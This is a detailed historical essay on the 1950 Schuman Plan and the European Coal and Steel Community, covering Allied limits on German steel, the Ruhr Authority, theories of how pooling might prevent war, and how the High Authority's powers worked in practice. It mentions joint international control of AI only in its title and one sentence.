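# Pooling coal and steel to prevent a Franco-German war, and what it implies for joint control of AI

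## The German coal and steel question and the French proposal of 1950

The European Coal and Steel Community (the Community) was an organisation of six states (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) that ran a common market in coal and steel from 1952 to 2002. The European Union descends from it. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it in Paris on 9 May 1950, five years after the end of the Second World War. France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870, and Schuman argued that a fourth would become impossible if the two countries placed their coal and steel under one authority. Under this arrangement, known as pooling, owners would keep their mines and mills, but the countries would share a set of rules and a body to apply them. Some proposals to place advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under joint international control rest on similar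 reasoning.

### Coke, iron ore and the Ruhr

Steel went into the guns, shells, tanks, ships and railways of both world wars, and making it required coal. Blast furnaces need coke, a hard fuel made by baking certain kinds of coal, to turn iron ore into iron. The Ruhr district of north-western Germany had plenty of this coking coal. Lorraine, in eastern France, had one of Europe's largest deposits of iron ore but not nearly enough coking coal to smelt it. French steelmakers therefore bought from the Ruhr, and whoever set the volume and price of Ruhr exports could influence French steel output. War also changed who controlled the ore, as Germany held a large part of the Lorraine field from 1871 to 1918 and again from 1940 to 1944.

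Jean Monnet, a French official who had organised Allied supplies in both world wars, was thinking about this problem well before 1950. *Un changement d'espérance* (Rieben, Nathusius and colleagues, 2000), a collection of documents from Monnet's foundation, reprints a recollection by his colleague Étienne Hirsch. In Algiers in the summer of 1943, Hirsch found Monnet deep in thought over a map of Europe marked with pencil lines. Monnet pointed to the Ruhr and Lorraine and said that all the danger came from there, because their coal and steel let France and Germany make weapons. He said the region would somehow have to be taken out of both countries' hands. Hirsch thought it utopian to take such rich territory away from sovereign states, and they found no answer that day.

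Hirsch published this in 1988, and hindsight may have made his account neater. Monnet's note of 5 August 1943, in the same collection, is firmer evidence. Monnet argued there that Europe would have no peace if its states rebuilt themselves on national sovereignty and economic protection. They would spend their resources on so-called key industries for national defence, and a peace treaty would allow some of them to have armies and forbid others. Monnet wrote that Europeans had tried that method in 1919 and knew the consequences.

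The reference was to the Treaty of Versailles, which imposed reparations on Germany and limited its sovereignty. *Europe Recast* (Dinan, 2014), a history of the European Union, describes how the reparations drained the German economy and gave nationalists a rallying cry against the democratic government that had signed the treaty. After 1945, French ministers feared that a revived Ruhr would rearm Germany and, more immediately, that it would undersell French steel or keep its coke at home. The obvious remedy was for the victors to control Germany, but that had already failed once.

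### The Allied limits on German steel

The four occupying powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) still tried to control German steel. In March 1946 they capped Germany's steel output at 5.8 million tons a year and its steelmaking capacity at 7.5 million. Time magazine reported that the cap was about a quarter of the prewar level and a compromise between a Soviet figure of 3 million and a British one of 12 million.

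The 1946 limit on steel lasted seventeen months in the zones that Britain and the United States occupied, which included the Ruhr. In August 1947 the two governments raised it there to 10.7 million tons. Their reasons, set out in the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), now in the collection German History in Documents and Images, were mostly economic. Unless the Germans made more steel, the occupiers would have to go on supporting them. The two zones already had at least 6 million more people than in 1936 and could not grow enough food. To pay for imports, they would have to export at least 15 per cent more goods by volume than before the war, and two-thirds of prewar exports had come from metals, machinery and chemicals, the industries that the 1946 plan cut hardest.

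The *Communiqué on Discussions* (1947) in the same collection records that the French delegation maintained its objections to the plan and that the British and American delegations declined to postpone it. The plan came out in Berlin the next day.

Two years later the occupiers gave up most of what remained of their programme for dismantling German heavy industry. The *Petersberg Agreement* (1949), made on 22 November between the Western Allies and Konrad Adenauer, chancellor of the new West German state, ended dismantling at seven named steel companies, among them the August Thyssen works at Duisburg. It kept a limit on steel output of 11.1 million tons a year. Because the furnaces were left standing, the limit depended on the occupiers' willingness to enforce it, which soon faded. Hansard's *HC Deb 29 January 1952 vol 495 cc22-3W* (1952) records a British minister telling the House of Commons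 that West Germany had made 13.5 million tons in 1951. The limit had not formally changed, but the occupying powers had agreed to let the Germans exceed it where the extra steel contributed to Western defence.

### The International Authority for the Ruhr

The second instrument dealt with who got the Ruhr's products. CVCE's *The Ruhr question*, a page of a research archive on European integration, traces it to France's objection that Britain and the United States seemed ready to let a future German government decide who owned the Ruhr's industries. France suggested an Allied regulatory body for coal and steel, and six governments (Belgium, Britain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States) created one in London on 28 April 1949.

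Under the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the Authority divided the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export by setting minimum exports. It could order an end to German transport rates, prices, quotas or tariffs that discriminated against foreign buyers. Its staff could demand reports, question witnesses and examine records and installations. These powers were strong on paper, especially the rights of inspection.

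The scheme had weaknesses in its voting and enforcement. The council had fifteen votes: three each for France, Britain, the United States and Germany, and one each for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Most decisions needed eight. France and its three small neighbours together had six, so France could not set a coke allocation without British, American or German votes, while the other three large members could set one without France. The occupation authorities would carry out the decisions while Allied control lasted, and they could modify an export allocation that clashed with an agreement between two or more occupying powers on financial aid to Germany. This allowed the powers paying for German recovery to put it ahead of French supply. After Allied control ended, the German government would become responsible for enforcing the controls on its own industry. The scheme also applied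 only to Germany and covered no mines or mills in Lorraine.

West Germany joined the Authority on 16 December 1949, according to the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1951), after Adenauer had promised at Petersberg to apply. In the *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman (30 October 1949)*, the American secretary of state had already reviewed the Allies' safeguards, including the Ruhr Authority, and asked whether they could safely be content with this legal framework. He answered, "I do not think so." Acheson thought a Germany that wanted to belong to Western Europe would be a better safeguard. He recalled that in the 1920s the victors had given German democrats too little support too late, and he proposed extending the Germans political credit that they had not yet fully earned. He wrote that France had to take the lead because the United States could not.

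Washington wanted to keep some controls over Germany that Paris was willing to give up. U.S. Department of State's *The United States Delegation at the Tripartite Foreign Ministers Meeting* (1950) records that in London on 11 May 1950, Schuman suggested giving up Allied controls over the German regional governments, and Acheson objected. Acheson expected the Allied High Commission, which supervised the West German government, to have great influence over the Germans for perhaps another eighteen months to two years. He wanted to use that time to bind them to the West, since they might later throw off any controls. A French minister could see that the cap and the Ruhr Authority were also losing their force, because both depended on an occupation that was winding down.

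### Monnet's memorandum

By then Monnet headed the French planning office, which ran the country's industrial modernisation. He and a handful of colleagues wrote two drafts of a declaration on 17 April 1950 and had reached a ninth by 6 May, according to the list of texts in CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration*. He also explained the idea to ministers in a memorandum dated 3 May, which the cabinet used as the basis for its discussion.

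The memorandum differs a good deal in emphasis from the declaration Schuman read out six days later. Monnet (1950), in *Note de réflexion de Jean Monnet (3 mai 1950)*, began with the cold war. He argued that leaders on both sides were fixed on making the adversary yield, that this rigidity would lead to a collision, and that "in fact, we are already at war." He then turned to Germany, which he saw as a growing danger to peace. He predicted that the Americans and the Soviets would not agree on reunifying it. He also thought that tying West Germany to the West by the usual means would raise the question of German arms and provoke the Soviet Union, but that the Americans would insist on it because they had no other idea and doubted that France was solid.

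Monnet then turned to steel. German firms sold steel at a price that French firms could not match, and the Germans were already asking to raise their output from 11 to 14 million tons. Monnet expected France to refuse, the Americans to insist, and France to give way with reservations. Meanwhile French output was level or even falling. He warned that Germany would export at dumping prices, French industrialists would call for protection, and the prewar cartels (agreements among producers to fix prices and share out markets) would return. Germany might also turn to markets in the East, backed by political agreements, and France would go back to limited, protected production. The proposed pool would let French industry start from the same base as German industry and remove the question of German domination.

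Monnet described a war between the two blocs, with Germany as a possible cause. A German attack on France hardly figures in any of this. Members of Monnet's group were even franker with American diplomats, as a report in the *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (1950) shows. They acknowledged that once competition was equal, Lorraine's heavy steel industry would tend to become larger than Germany's, though German industry could still expand. Hirsch added that perhaps 20 per cent of French coal capacity would have to close. One member's personal view was that the plan would remove French fear of German aggression, and with it any ground for opposing German rearmament.

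The plan had both economic and peace motives, and the two did not conflict. Dinan treats it as a response to rapid German recovery, and *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009), a study of French diplomacy, likewise presents the Community as the product of ordinary political bargains, with France determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. The memorandum fits that reading well, but Monnet wrote it to persuade ministers who were dealing with a steel problem, and the note of 1943 shows that the concern with peace predated the dispute over 14 million tons. An arrangement that secured coke for Lorraine on equal terms helped French steel and also removed one potential source of conflict between the two countries.

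### Telling Adenauer, Acheson and Bevin

Monnet and Schuman consulted very few officials and none of the steel companies. Schuman wrote to Adenauer on 7 May, and Adenauer answered the next day with an official letter and a personal one. American diplomats reported that he wanted to announce his support at once.

Acheson stopped in Paris on 8 May on his way to talks in London, and learned of the plan almost by accident. Shortly before the announcement, he warned Washington in a secret cable, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State* (1950), that something important might be coming, that the Americans had taken no part in it, and that officials should withhold comment. In a 10 May cable with the same title (Acheson, 1950), he added that Schuman had mentioned the idea only casually, and that Monnet had explained it more fully to John McCloy, the American high commissioner in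 Germany, the night before the announcement. Acheson was careful to credit the French with the initiative, but he was also wary, because the pool might turn out to be a cartel and French governments had tried before to get control over investment and management in the Ruhr.

The French cabinet approved the proposal on the morning of 9 May after a very short discussion. Schuman presented it to the press in Paris at six that evening, and Adenauer spoke in Bonn at eight. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had heard nothing beforehand, and complained two days later. In the *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950), Schuman explained that there had been a danger of leaks and that the French had wanted to produce a psychological shock. He said the impasse over international control of the Ruhr and the deadlock over Law 75, an occupation law for reorganising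 the Ruhr's coal and steel firms, were also part of the reason for the plan and had made the French feel obliged to hurry.

### What Schuman proposed

The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* gives the full text of the declaration. Schuman began by saying that peace requires creative efforts in proportion to the dangers that threaten it, and that the lack of a united Europe had led to war. He said Europe would be united gradually, through concrete achievements that created real solidarity, and that the old opposition between France and Germany had to end first.

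The central proposal was to place all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. This would lay common foundations for economic development, as a first step towards a European federation. It would also change the fate of regions that had long made munitions and had suffered most from them. The solidarity in production would make it plain that war between France and Germany was "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". All members would get the basic materials of industry on the same terms and offer their output to the whole world, and a richer Europe could pursue the development of Africa.

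Schuman then said the High Authority would modernise production, supply coal and steel on identical terms in all the member countries, develop exports jointly, and equalise and improve the living conditions of workers in the two industries. Customs duties on coal and steel traded between members would end at once, as would transport rates that favoured one country's goods. Because the members started from very different conditions, a transitional period would include a production and investment plan, payments to even out prices, and a fund to help firms reorganise. Schuman contrasted this plan with a cartel, which restricts production and keeps profits high.

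Schuman proposed that the governments negotiate a treaty, with an arbitrator to break deadlocks, and that their parliaments ratify it. The governments would appoint independent people to the High Authority, with equal representation, and choose its chairman by agreement. Its decisions would bind the member countries, subject to appeal, and a United Nations representative would report publicly on its work twice a year. Schuman left the ownership of firms open. The High Authority would respect the powers of the Ruhr Authority and the other obligations the Allies had imposed on Germany, for as long as these remained in force.

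That last clause made the proposal easier for the other occupying powers to accept, but the plan departed from the old Allied controls, which had capped German steel and rationed its sale. Schuman proposed to expand production on both sides of the frontier and to place France under the same authority as Germany. The declaration contained no ceiling on steel and no rule about arms.

Six governments signed the treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951, but Britain stayed out. The treaty entered into force on 23 July 1952 and expired on 23 July 2002. The High Authority became the Community's executive, with power to bind governments and firms within the limits of the treaty. Tractatenblad (1953) records that the governments behind the Ruhr Authority agreed to wind it up once the treaty was in force.

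France and Germany have not fought since, but they might not have fought even without the pooling of coal and steel. West Germany had no army when it signed the treaty, American troops were stationed there, and both countries feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other.

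## Three meanings of "materially impossible"

The phrase "materially impossible" was a late addition to the French proposal. The typed texts of the first four drafts, which Rieben and colleagues reproduce, mention the munitions districts but do not claim that a new war would be impossible. That claim first appears in the typed text of the fifth draft, dated 27 April 1950, directly after the proposal for a High Authority. Schuman (1950) kept it in *The Declaration of 9 May 1950* and attributed the impossibility to "the solidarity in production thus established", but he did not explain how this solidarity would prevent a war.

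At least three ways of preventing war fit the phrase "materially impossible". Denial keeps a state from getting the materials it would need to fight. Detection makes preparations visible early enough for others to respond. Entanglement makes the two economies depend on each other, so that each side would lose more from a war. Only denial makes war literally impossible. Under detection a government can still attack, though without surprise, and under entanglement it can still attack if it accepts the greater loss. One mechanism can also fail where another works. A country that had stockpiled steel for years could fight without new supplies, so denial would fail, but its neighbours might have noticed the stockpile growing.

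### Denial

Denial works only if war requires large amounts of the material and the state has no substitute for it, whether another material, a stockpile or a foreign supplier. The authority must also be able to withhold the material from a government that is determined to have it. This last condition is the hardest to meet because mines and mills stand on national soil, within reach of the national police and army. If the authority can only issue orders, the government can ignore them, so the authority would need its own guards or an outside power willing to enforce its decisions.

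The geography of the industry could also make war materially impossible. If Lorraine's furnaces burn Ruhr coke and the Ruhr's furnaces smelt Lorraine ore, war cuts off both supplies without anyone having to enforce anything. This may be the most literal sense of "solidarity in production". But the protection lasts only until one side captures what it lacks, as Germany captured the Lorraine ore in 1940, and it does little against a short war that an army can fight from stockpiles.

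Monnet came closest to arguing for denial on 23 May 1950, when he explained the plan to the Allied High Commission. The minutes, in CVCE's *Statement by Jean Monnet to the Council of the Allied High Commission* (1950), give his words in reported speech. He said that the public associated the coal of the Ruhr and the steel of Lorraine with security, and that people were bound to back a plan to keep the two materials out of a war. He was arguing that the plan would be popular, and did not say how the High Authority would keep steel out of an arms factory. The operating problems he went on to discuss (selling prices, market sharing, subsidies, and funds to help firms convert) were commercial.

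Monnet wrote about the materials in much the same way a quarter of a century later. In *Extracts from Jean Monnet's Memoirs*, he called coal and steel the raw materials of weapons and the key to economic power, and compared their symbolic weight in 1950 with that of nuclear energy in the 1970s. He wrote that pooling them would reduce their "malign prestige". Some people took the promise more literally. In a passage that Rieben and colleagues reprint, Monnet recalled two young soldiers on leave at a café on the Île de Ré in August 1950. One was sure the Schuman Plan meant soldiers would no longer go to war.

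In the telegram of 12 May 1950, Acheson reported that a French informant close to Monnet, pressed on how the plan related to the West's additional defence effort, had replied that it would help to produce armaments as efficiently as possible in a common effort. This account fits badly with denial. A pool could in principle supply steel for a shared defence and refuse it for a war between members, but only if its authority controlled what buyers did with the steel, because the same plate serves either purpose. That is a much larger task than controlling how much the mills made.

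### Detection

The evidence for detection comes from a private letter. Adenauer (1976), in *Erinnerungen*, recalled that Schuman sent him a handwritten personal letter along with the official one about the plan. By his account, Schuman wrote that his purpose was political, not economic. The French feared that Germany would attack them once it had recovered, and Schuman could imagine that Germans wanted security too. He added that rearmament shows first in higher output of coal, iron and steel, and that an institution that let both countries notice the first signs of it would reassure the French enormously.

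In the German, rearmament "mache sich zuerst fühlbar" (makes itself felt first) in output, so rising output is a symptom that a neighbour can watch for. The French edition, Adenauer (1965), in *Mémoires*, is close to this. In the English version that Monnet quotes, rearmament "would have to begin" with increased production. This is a stronger claim, because it makes increased production a step that no rearming state can skip. Someone who controlled that step could block rearmament altogether, which would be denial.

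The surviving letter of 7 May does not contain the argument or mention rearmament. Schuman (1950), in *Letter from Robert Schuman to Konrad Adenauer*, repeated the opening of the declaration and its central proposal, and promised a system that would permanently turn economic relations between the two countries towards peaceful cooperation. The case for detection therefore rests on Adenauer's summary of the other letter, in memoirs published fifteen years later. Adenauer (1950), in *Personal reply by Konrad Adenauer to Robert Schuman*, thanked Schuman for "the letter" about cooperation on coal, steel and iron, but it is unclear which letter he meant. He did send both an official and a personal reply, which fits his memory of having received two letters. He also had no obvious reason to invent an argument that cast suspicion on his own country.

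A neighbour can detect rearmament from the authority's figures only if three conditions hold. First, rearmament must change something that the authority counts. A country that moved steel from bridges and cars to tanks could rearm without raising total output, so the neighbour would need to know what the mills were making and who was buying it. Second, the figures must be reliable, so someone outside the suspected government's control must be able to check them. Third, the neighbour must be able to tell rearmament from an ordinary boom. In the spring of 1950 the Germans were seeking to raise steel output by more than a quarter, yet Monnet had treated the increase as a commercial threat.

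Finally, the warning helps only if it comes early enough for a response and somebody is willing to respond. The figures may do more good in quiet years, when reliable figures showing no rearmament allow both governments to spend less on arms and to discount rumours about each other. Schuman emphasised this benefit, if Adenauer reported him correctly.

### Warning time: an illustration with invented numbers

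Suppose country A needs eighteen months to rearm, from its first extra order of steel to the day its forces are ready to attack country B. Steel firms in both countries report their output to a common authority at the end of each calendar quarter, and the authority publishes the figures the same day.

If A starts on 1 January, the March figures show the rise three months into the programme, leaving B fifteen months. B may attribute the rise to a building boom and wait for the June figures, which leaves twelve months. A can also gain a few weeks by starting mid-quarter. If it starts in mid-February, the March figures cover only six weeks of extra output, which B may overlook, and the June figures leave B thirteen and a half months.

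Whether this is enough depends on how long B needs to respond. If B needs a year to build up its defences or bring in an ally, acting on the March figures leaves it three months to spare, while waiting until June leaves it none.

Now suppose rearming takes two months. A starts on 1 January and is ready at the end of February, a month before the first figures come out. With monthly reports, the January figures would give B one month's warning, but a second set to confirm them would come out only on the day A was ready.

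| Time A needs to rearm | Reports | Warning if B acts on the first report | Warning if B waits for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | every three months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 2 months | every three months | none (one month too late) | none (four months too late) |
| 2 months | every month | 1 month | none |

B's warning is the time A needs to rearm minus the time B needs to get a figure it trusts. Detection works only if that warning is at least as long as B's own preparations. Better reporting can get B the figure sooner, but the warning can never be longer than A's rearmament. In the faster case, even an inspector who noticed A's first order on the first day could give B only two months' warning, and B needs twelve to prepare. B would therefore have to keep its forces ready all the time, so detection would save it very little.

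### Entanglement

Adenauer accepted the plan at once because, he said, it matched his own long-held idea of a *Verflechtung*, or interlocking, of Europe's key industries. This differs from the reason he attributed to Schuman. Monnet also expected the industries to grow together. He told the High Commission on 23 May that coal and steel mattered so much to national economies that pooling them was bound to bring those economies more or less into line with each other.

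Monnet's best example was Italy. For several months the Italian parliament had been considering a bill to build large steelworks in the north, costing billions of lire, which would have given Italy some independence in steel. Under the plan Italy could buy all the steel it wanted at the lowest producer's price, so the steelworks would no longer make sense. The Italian government had withdrawn the bill a few days earlier, and Monnet claimed this as the plan's first positive result. A country that gives up its own capacity because it expects to buy from its neighbours will lose more if it later quarrels with them. The same would happen wherever the common market closed inefficient mines and mills, as Monnet expected. But no treaty existed yet, so the Italian decision is at most evidence about expectations, and the explanation for it is Monnet's own.

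Entanglement prevents a war only if the loss of trade would be large enough to change a government's choice. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain from a war, after allowing for the chance of defeat and the toll of fighting, and let *L* be what it would lose through broken trade. If *G* is below zero, the government stays at peace even without trade, and if *G* is greater than *L*, it fights despite the trade. Trade prevents war only when *G* is above zero and *L* is greater than *G*. Heavy trade between two countries at peace is therefore weak evidence that trade kept the peace, because they may have had nothing to gain from fighting.

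The government must also take the loss into account, and a regime that cares little about its steelworkers or their customers may not. It must expect the trade to continue if it stays at peace, since a state that expects to be cut off soon anyway has less to lose by going to war. Finally, conquest must not be another way to get the same goods, as it had been with coal and iron. Dependence on a rival's coke had been a motive for seizing the Ruhr. Monnet wrote that neither France nor Germany had felt secure without controlling all the resources of the area their frontier divided, and that war settled their rival claims only until the loser was ready for revenge.

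A common authority could change that by guaranteeing supply. If French mills can always buy Ruhr coke on the same terms as German mills, France gains much less by holding the Ruhr. This is probably the most persuasive reading of Schuman's sentence, because he immediately went on to promise all members the basic materials of industry on the same terms. But it is hard to reconcile with denial, which requires an authority that can cut a member off, because members will give up their own mines only if they trust the authority not to do that.

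### The fusion of interests

Schuman also hoped for political union. He said that the pool would bring about a "fusion of interest", from which a wider and deeper community might grow between countries long divided by bloodshed, and that it would lay the first concrete foundation of a European federation. On this view, as governments got used to settling disputes through common institutions, they would hand over further powers, until France and Germany no longer decided separately whether to go to war. Such a union could outlast the military importance of coal. Denial, detection and entanglement could all work between states that never united.

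Paul Reuter's account of the drafting suggests that the political aim came before the choice of coal and steel. Reuter, a law professor who helped write the first draft, recalled in 1980 a conversation he had with Monnet on 12 April 1950; Rieben and colleagues reprint his recollection. Monnet asked him about a Franco-German parliament, and Reuter made a face. Monnet then wondered about reviving something like Lotharingia, the medieval kingdom between France and Germany, out of the Low Countries, Lorraine, the Saar, Alsace and Switzerland. Reuter objected that people on the frontier had suffered too much to accept looser ties with their own countries, and suggested an economic plan for the border regions instead. Those regions lived by heavy industry, so the discussion moved easily to coal and steel. It took until 16 April for everyone to agree that the plan should cover the two industries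 as a whole.

The first draft stated the political aim openly. It proposed a breach in national sovereignty that was, in Monnet's words, "narrow enough to secure consent, but deep enough to open the way" to the unity that peace required. The second draft, dated the same day, dropped this sentence and ended with the foundations of a federation. Yet on 23 May, two weeks after Schuman had promised a first step towards federation, Monnet told the High Commission that the federal concept was "inapt" for countries so developed and so diverse. He preferred to start from common interests on particular matters and expected closer relations in other fields to follow. He may have been reassuring his listeners, who included a sceptical British general, but the process he described was slow. It could hardly have restrained a German government in the pool's first years, so peace would have to depend on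 something else until those closer relations had developed.

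## What the High Authority could do, and what it did

Schuman's declaration filled about a page. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (European Communities, 1951), which the six governments signed in April 1951, has a hundred articles, most of them about prices, freight rates, cartels and voting. Its preamble is about safeguarding world peace, but the articles never mention weapons or armies. The Community's stated task was to promote growth, jobs and living standards through a common market, with as little direct intervention as possible.

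### Pooling without a change of owner

Article 83 did not change who owned the mines and mills. In ordinary times, owners still decided how much to make, where to invest and whom to sell to, and kept the profit, but they had to follow common rules. A Ruhr coal company, for example, could not charge a steelmaker in Lorraine more than one in Essen because the buyer was French, divide up the market with other producers, or merge with a rival without the High Authority's permission. The governments gave up duties, quotas and subsidies in the coal and steel trade among themselves, but kept most of their say over wages, taxes and trade with the rest of the world.

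Nine people ran the High Authority, with no more than two from any one country. The governments chose eight of them by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Members could not take instructions from a government. They also could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business while in office or for three years afterwards. They decided by majority. They could issue decisions, which were binding in full; recommendations, which set a binding aim but let the recipient choose the method; and opinions, which were not binding. The Authority had its own income from a levy on coal and steel firms of up to 1 per cent of the value of their output.

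The High Authority's power to act alone varied with the issue. The treaty often required it to consult others first, but consultation did not give them a veto.

| What the High Authority could do | Whose agreement it needed | Penalties for firms |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information and check it | Nobody's | Up to 1% of annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the breach lasted |
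| Enforce published prices | Nobody's | Up to twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence |
| Forbid cartels | Nobody's | Up to twice the turnover on the products concerned, or 10% of annual turnover if the cartel restricted output |
| Undo unauthorised mergers | Nobody's | Fines and a forced sale of the assets |
| Limit output in a glut | A majority of the governments, including at least one large producer | Up to the value of the excess output |
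| Share out coal and steel in a shortage | All the governments; if they disagreed, nobody's | Up to twice the value of goods not made, not delivered or diverted |

In each country, the High Authority's inspectors had the same rights as national tax inspectors. But to collect a fine, the High Authority had to use the legal procedures of the firm's country, after a minister there had certified the decision as authentic. Only the Community's Court could lawfully suspend collection, but the High Authority had no bailiffs or police of its own to collect the money itself.

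The High Authority had less control over investment than Schuman's talk of modernising production suggests. It could lend money to firms, guarantee their loans, require them to submit their investment plans in advance and publish an opinion on those plans. If a project depended on subsidies or discrimination that the treaty prohibited, the High Authority could bar the firm from using outside money to fund it. It could not order a firm to build a new mill or stop a firm from building one with its own money.

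### How the ministers got their Council

The six delegations began work in Paris on 20 June 1950, and the French handed over a working document on 24 June, according to CVCE's *Rapport sur les travaux poursuivis à Paris* (1950). Monnet, who led the French delegation and chaired the conference, wanted a High Authority that stood above the governments. The Dutch resisted this most strongly. *The Schuman Plan* (Chira-Pascanut, 2012), a dissertation based partly on Monnet's papers, follows the dispute through the minutes.

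Before the talks, the Dutch cabinet's committee for economic affairs had drafted instructions for a council of ministers that could overturn a High Authority decision at the request of a single member. The American ambassador in The Hague reported in July that the Dutch also wanted ministers to be able to instruct the High Authority, by a three-quarters majority, on defence matters in coal and steel. Dirk Spierenburg, who led the Dutch delegation, argued on 3 July that it was dangerous to give a council of technicians "exorbitant powers". Suetens, the Belgian delegate, doubted that anyone could be as independent as the plan required, however well the governments chose the members.

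Monnet first tried to limit the ministers' role. On 12 July he suggested regular meetings, perhaps every quarter, at which the High Authority would tell them what it had done and hear their views. Spierenburg was not satisfied and threatened to walk out of the conference. By 20 July the delegations had agreed on a committee of ministers that would work alongside the High Authority without commanding it. The Dutch then pressed for a council that could enlarge its own powers by a unanimous vote. The German delegate in particular thought this dangerous, and the conference decided that only a treaty amendment could enlarge the council's powers.

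The committee became the Council of Ministers, with one minister from each government. It could not give the High Authority general orders, but the High Authority needed its assent for some of the most important measures. Assent required a majority that included at least one state producing a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or Germany. A tied vote counted as assent only if two such states were in favour.

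The High Authority's power over firms survived the talks better. Industrial federations from all six countries protested in January 1951 that the draft treaty would create a "superstate monopoly", and German industry fought hard for its cartels. Monnet threatened to abandon the conference rather than give up the rules on cartels and mergers, and the Americans helped him draft the clauses and press the Germans. He made one concession on the central sales organisation for Ruhr coal. He had first wanted each producer to sell for itself, but he agreed that several selling organisations could replace the central one. He had conceded to the Dutch early on that the High Authority would stay out of wages and labour conditions, and the treaty let it intervene there only in narrow cases, such as when firms cut wages to compete.

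The Court and the Assembly also supervised the High Authority. The Court had seven judges and could annul a decision that broke the treaty, exceeded the High Authority's powers, abused them or ignored an essential procedure. Governments, the Council and any firm that was the subject of a decision could sue. The judges could not normally review the High Authority's assessment of the economy. National parliaments were to choose the Assembly's 78 members from their own ranks, unless a country preferred direct elections. The Assembly debated the High Authority's annual report and could force all nine members of the High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure, but it had no vote on ordinary decisions about prices or output.

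### What was to happen when coal ran short

Under Article 59, the High Authority acted first in a shortage. It had to consult a committee of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers, and then find that the shortage was serious and that milder measures, such as action on prices, would not be enough. It reported this to the Council and, unless the ministers unanimously decided otherwise, proposed what to do. If the High Authority did nothing, any government could take the matter to the Council, but the ministers had to be unanimous to recognise a shortage.

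Next the Council had to agree, again unanimously, on priorities. It divided the available coal and steel among the coal and steel industries, exports, and all other uses. The High Authority then drew up production programmes that firms had to carry out.

If the ministers could not agree, the High Authority shared out the supplies itself. It had to base each country's share on consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal came from. Each government then distributed its country's share at home, except that the High Authority divided the portion set aside for the coal and steel industries among individual firms. A firm that diverted goods, or failed to make or deliver them as ordered, faced a fine of up to twice their value. The High Authority needed the Council's assent to restrict exports to countries outside the Community.

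If the German government wanted to keep Ruhr coal for German homes in a cold winter, it could veto the Council's plan. But the decision would then pass to the High Authority, which would have to give France a share based on French needs, so the German government would have a reason to compromise in the Council. This arrangement was a large gain for France over the Ruhr Authority, where the other large members could outvote France. It was also the closest the treaty came to what Schuman had described, a common body deciding who got German coal.

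In a glut, by contrast, the High Authority had to ask the Council to recognise a "manifest crisis" under Article 58 before it could set production quotas, and the ministers could refuse. The governments had given the High Authority the most power in a shortage, which was what they feared in 1950, but the markets of the following decades mostly had too much coal, and later too much steel.

### Prices on paper and prices in fact

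The common market for coal, iron ore and scrap opened in February 1953, and the one for ordinary steel in May. In their history of the Community's fifty years, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, Alter and Steinberg (2007) note that the governments formally abolished tariffs and quotas that were not in force at the time. The barriers that mattered were harder to see, and included cheap state-backed loans, tax credits, national price controls and railway rates that favoured local producers.

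The High Authority's first real test was enforcing price lists. The treaty required firms to publish their prices so that buyers and competitors could see whether a seller was charging foreigners more. When demand for steel weakened, many firms sold below their lists. According to an opinion by an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court (available on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database), the High Authority punished nobody and took no action against possible cartels. It waited eight months before adopting three new decisions on prices on 7 January 1954. One let firms depart from their published prices by up to 2.5 per cent on average without issuing a new list. This allowance became known as the Monnet margin, after the High Authority's first president.

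The French and Italian governments sued the High Authority. In December 1954 the Court of Justice (1954) annulled the article that created the margin and rejected the rest of the Italian case. In the parallel French case, *France v ECSC High Authority* (1954), the judges held that firms had to publish exact prices before any sale, and that the High Authority could decide the details of publication but could not allow firms to depart from their published prices. The ruling restored the rule but did not make firms obey it. Alter and Steinberg write that the High Authority was the only body really being held to the Community's rules.

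That remark is a little too sweeping, because the Court also ruled against governments. In one of the 226 coal and steel cases it heard between 1953 and 1963, a Dutch coal association challenged a German bonus for miners that gave German coal an advantage. The Court found the bonus illegal in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964 after years of prodding by the High Authority. So a government that lost in court could eventually comply, but its industry could keep the benefit for years before then.

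Alter and Steinberg describe how governments kept building up their national industries. France controlled steel prices at home in breach of the treaty and arranged mergers to create larger firms. Germany let the Allied programme to break up its large companies lapse. Italy had won a five-year transition period to protect its steelmakers, and its exceptions continued after that. Monnet had counted Italy's withdrawal of its steelworks bill as the plan's first success, but Italy built up the industry anyway. Its steel output rose from 3 million tons in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961 and 12.7 million in 1965. During the 1960s the state put large sums into steelmaking in the south, where it wanted jobs and votes, although imports would have been cheaper.

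French steelmakers also found that they depended less on the Ruhr than they had feared, because cheaper transport and plentiful American coking coal gave them another source. The Community did not cause this change, which removed much of the original quarrel over coke.

### The coal vote of 1959

By the late 1950s the mines could not sell all the coal they produced. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) attributes the glut to oil, gas and cheap American coal, which became even cheaper as Atlantic freight rates fell. Even Ruhr coal, the most competitive in the Community, piled up unsold, and the old mines of southern Belgium suffered most.

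The High Authority wanted to declare a manifest crisis, cap each producer's output and restrict imports. Shortly before the vote, Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported resistance from several member governments. Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, preferred national tariffs on imported coal and taxes on competing fuels. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying American coal. The French hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, since the cut would help the Belgians by exporting unemployment to France.

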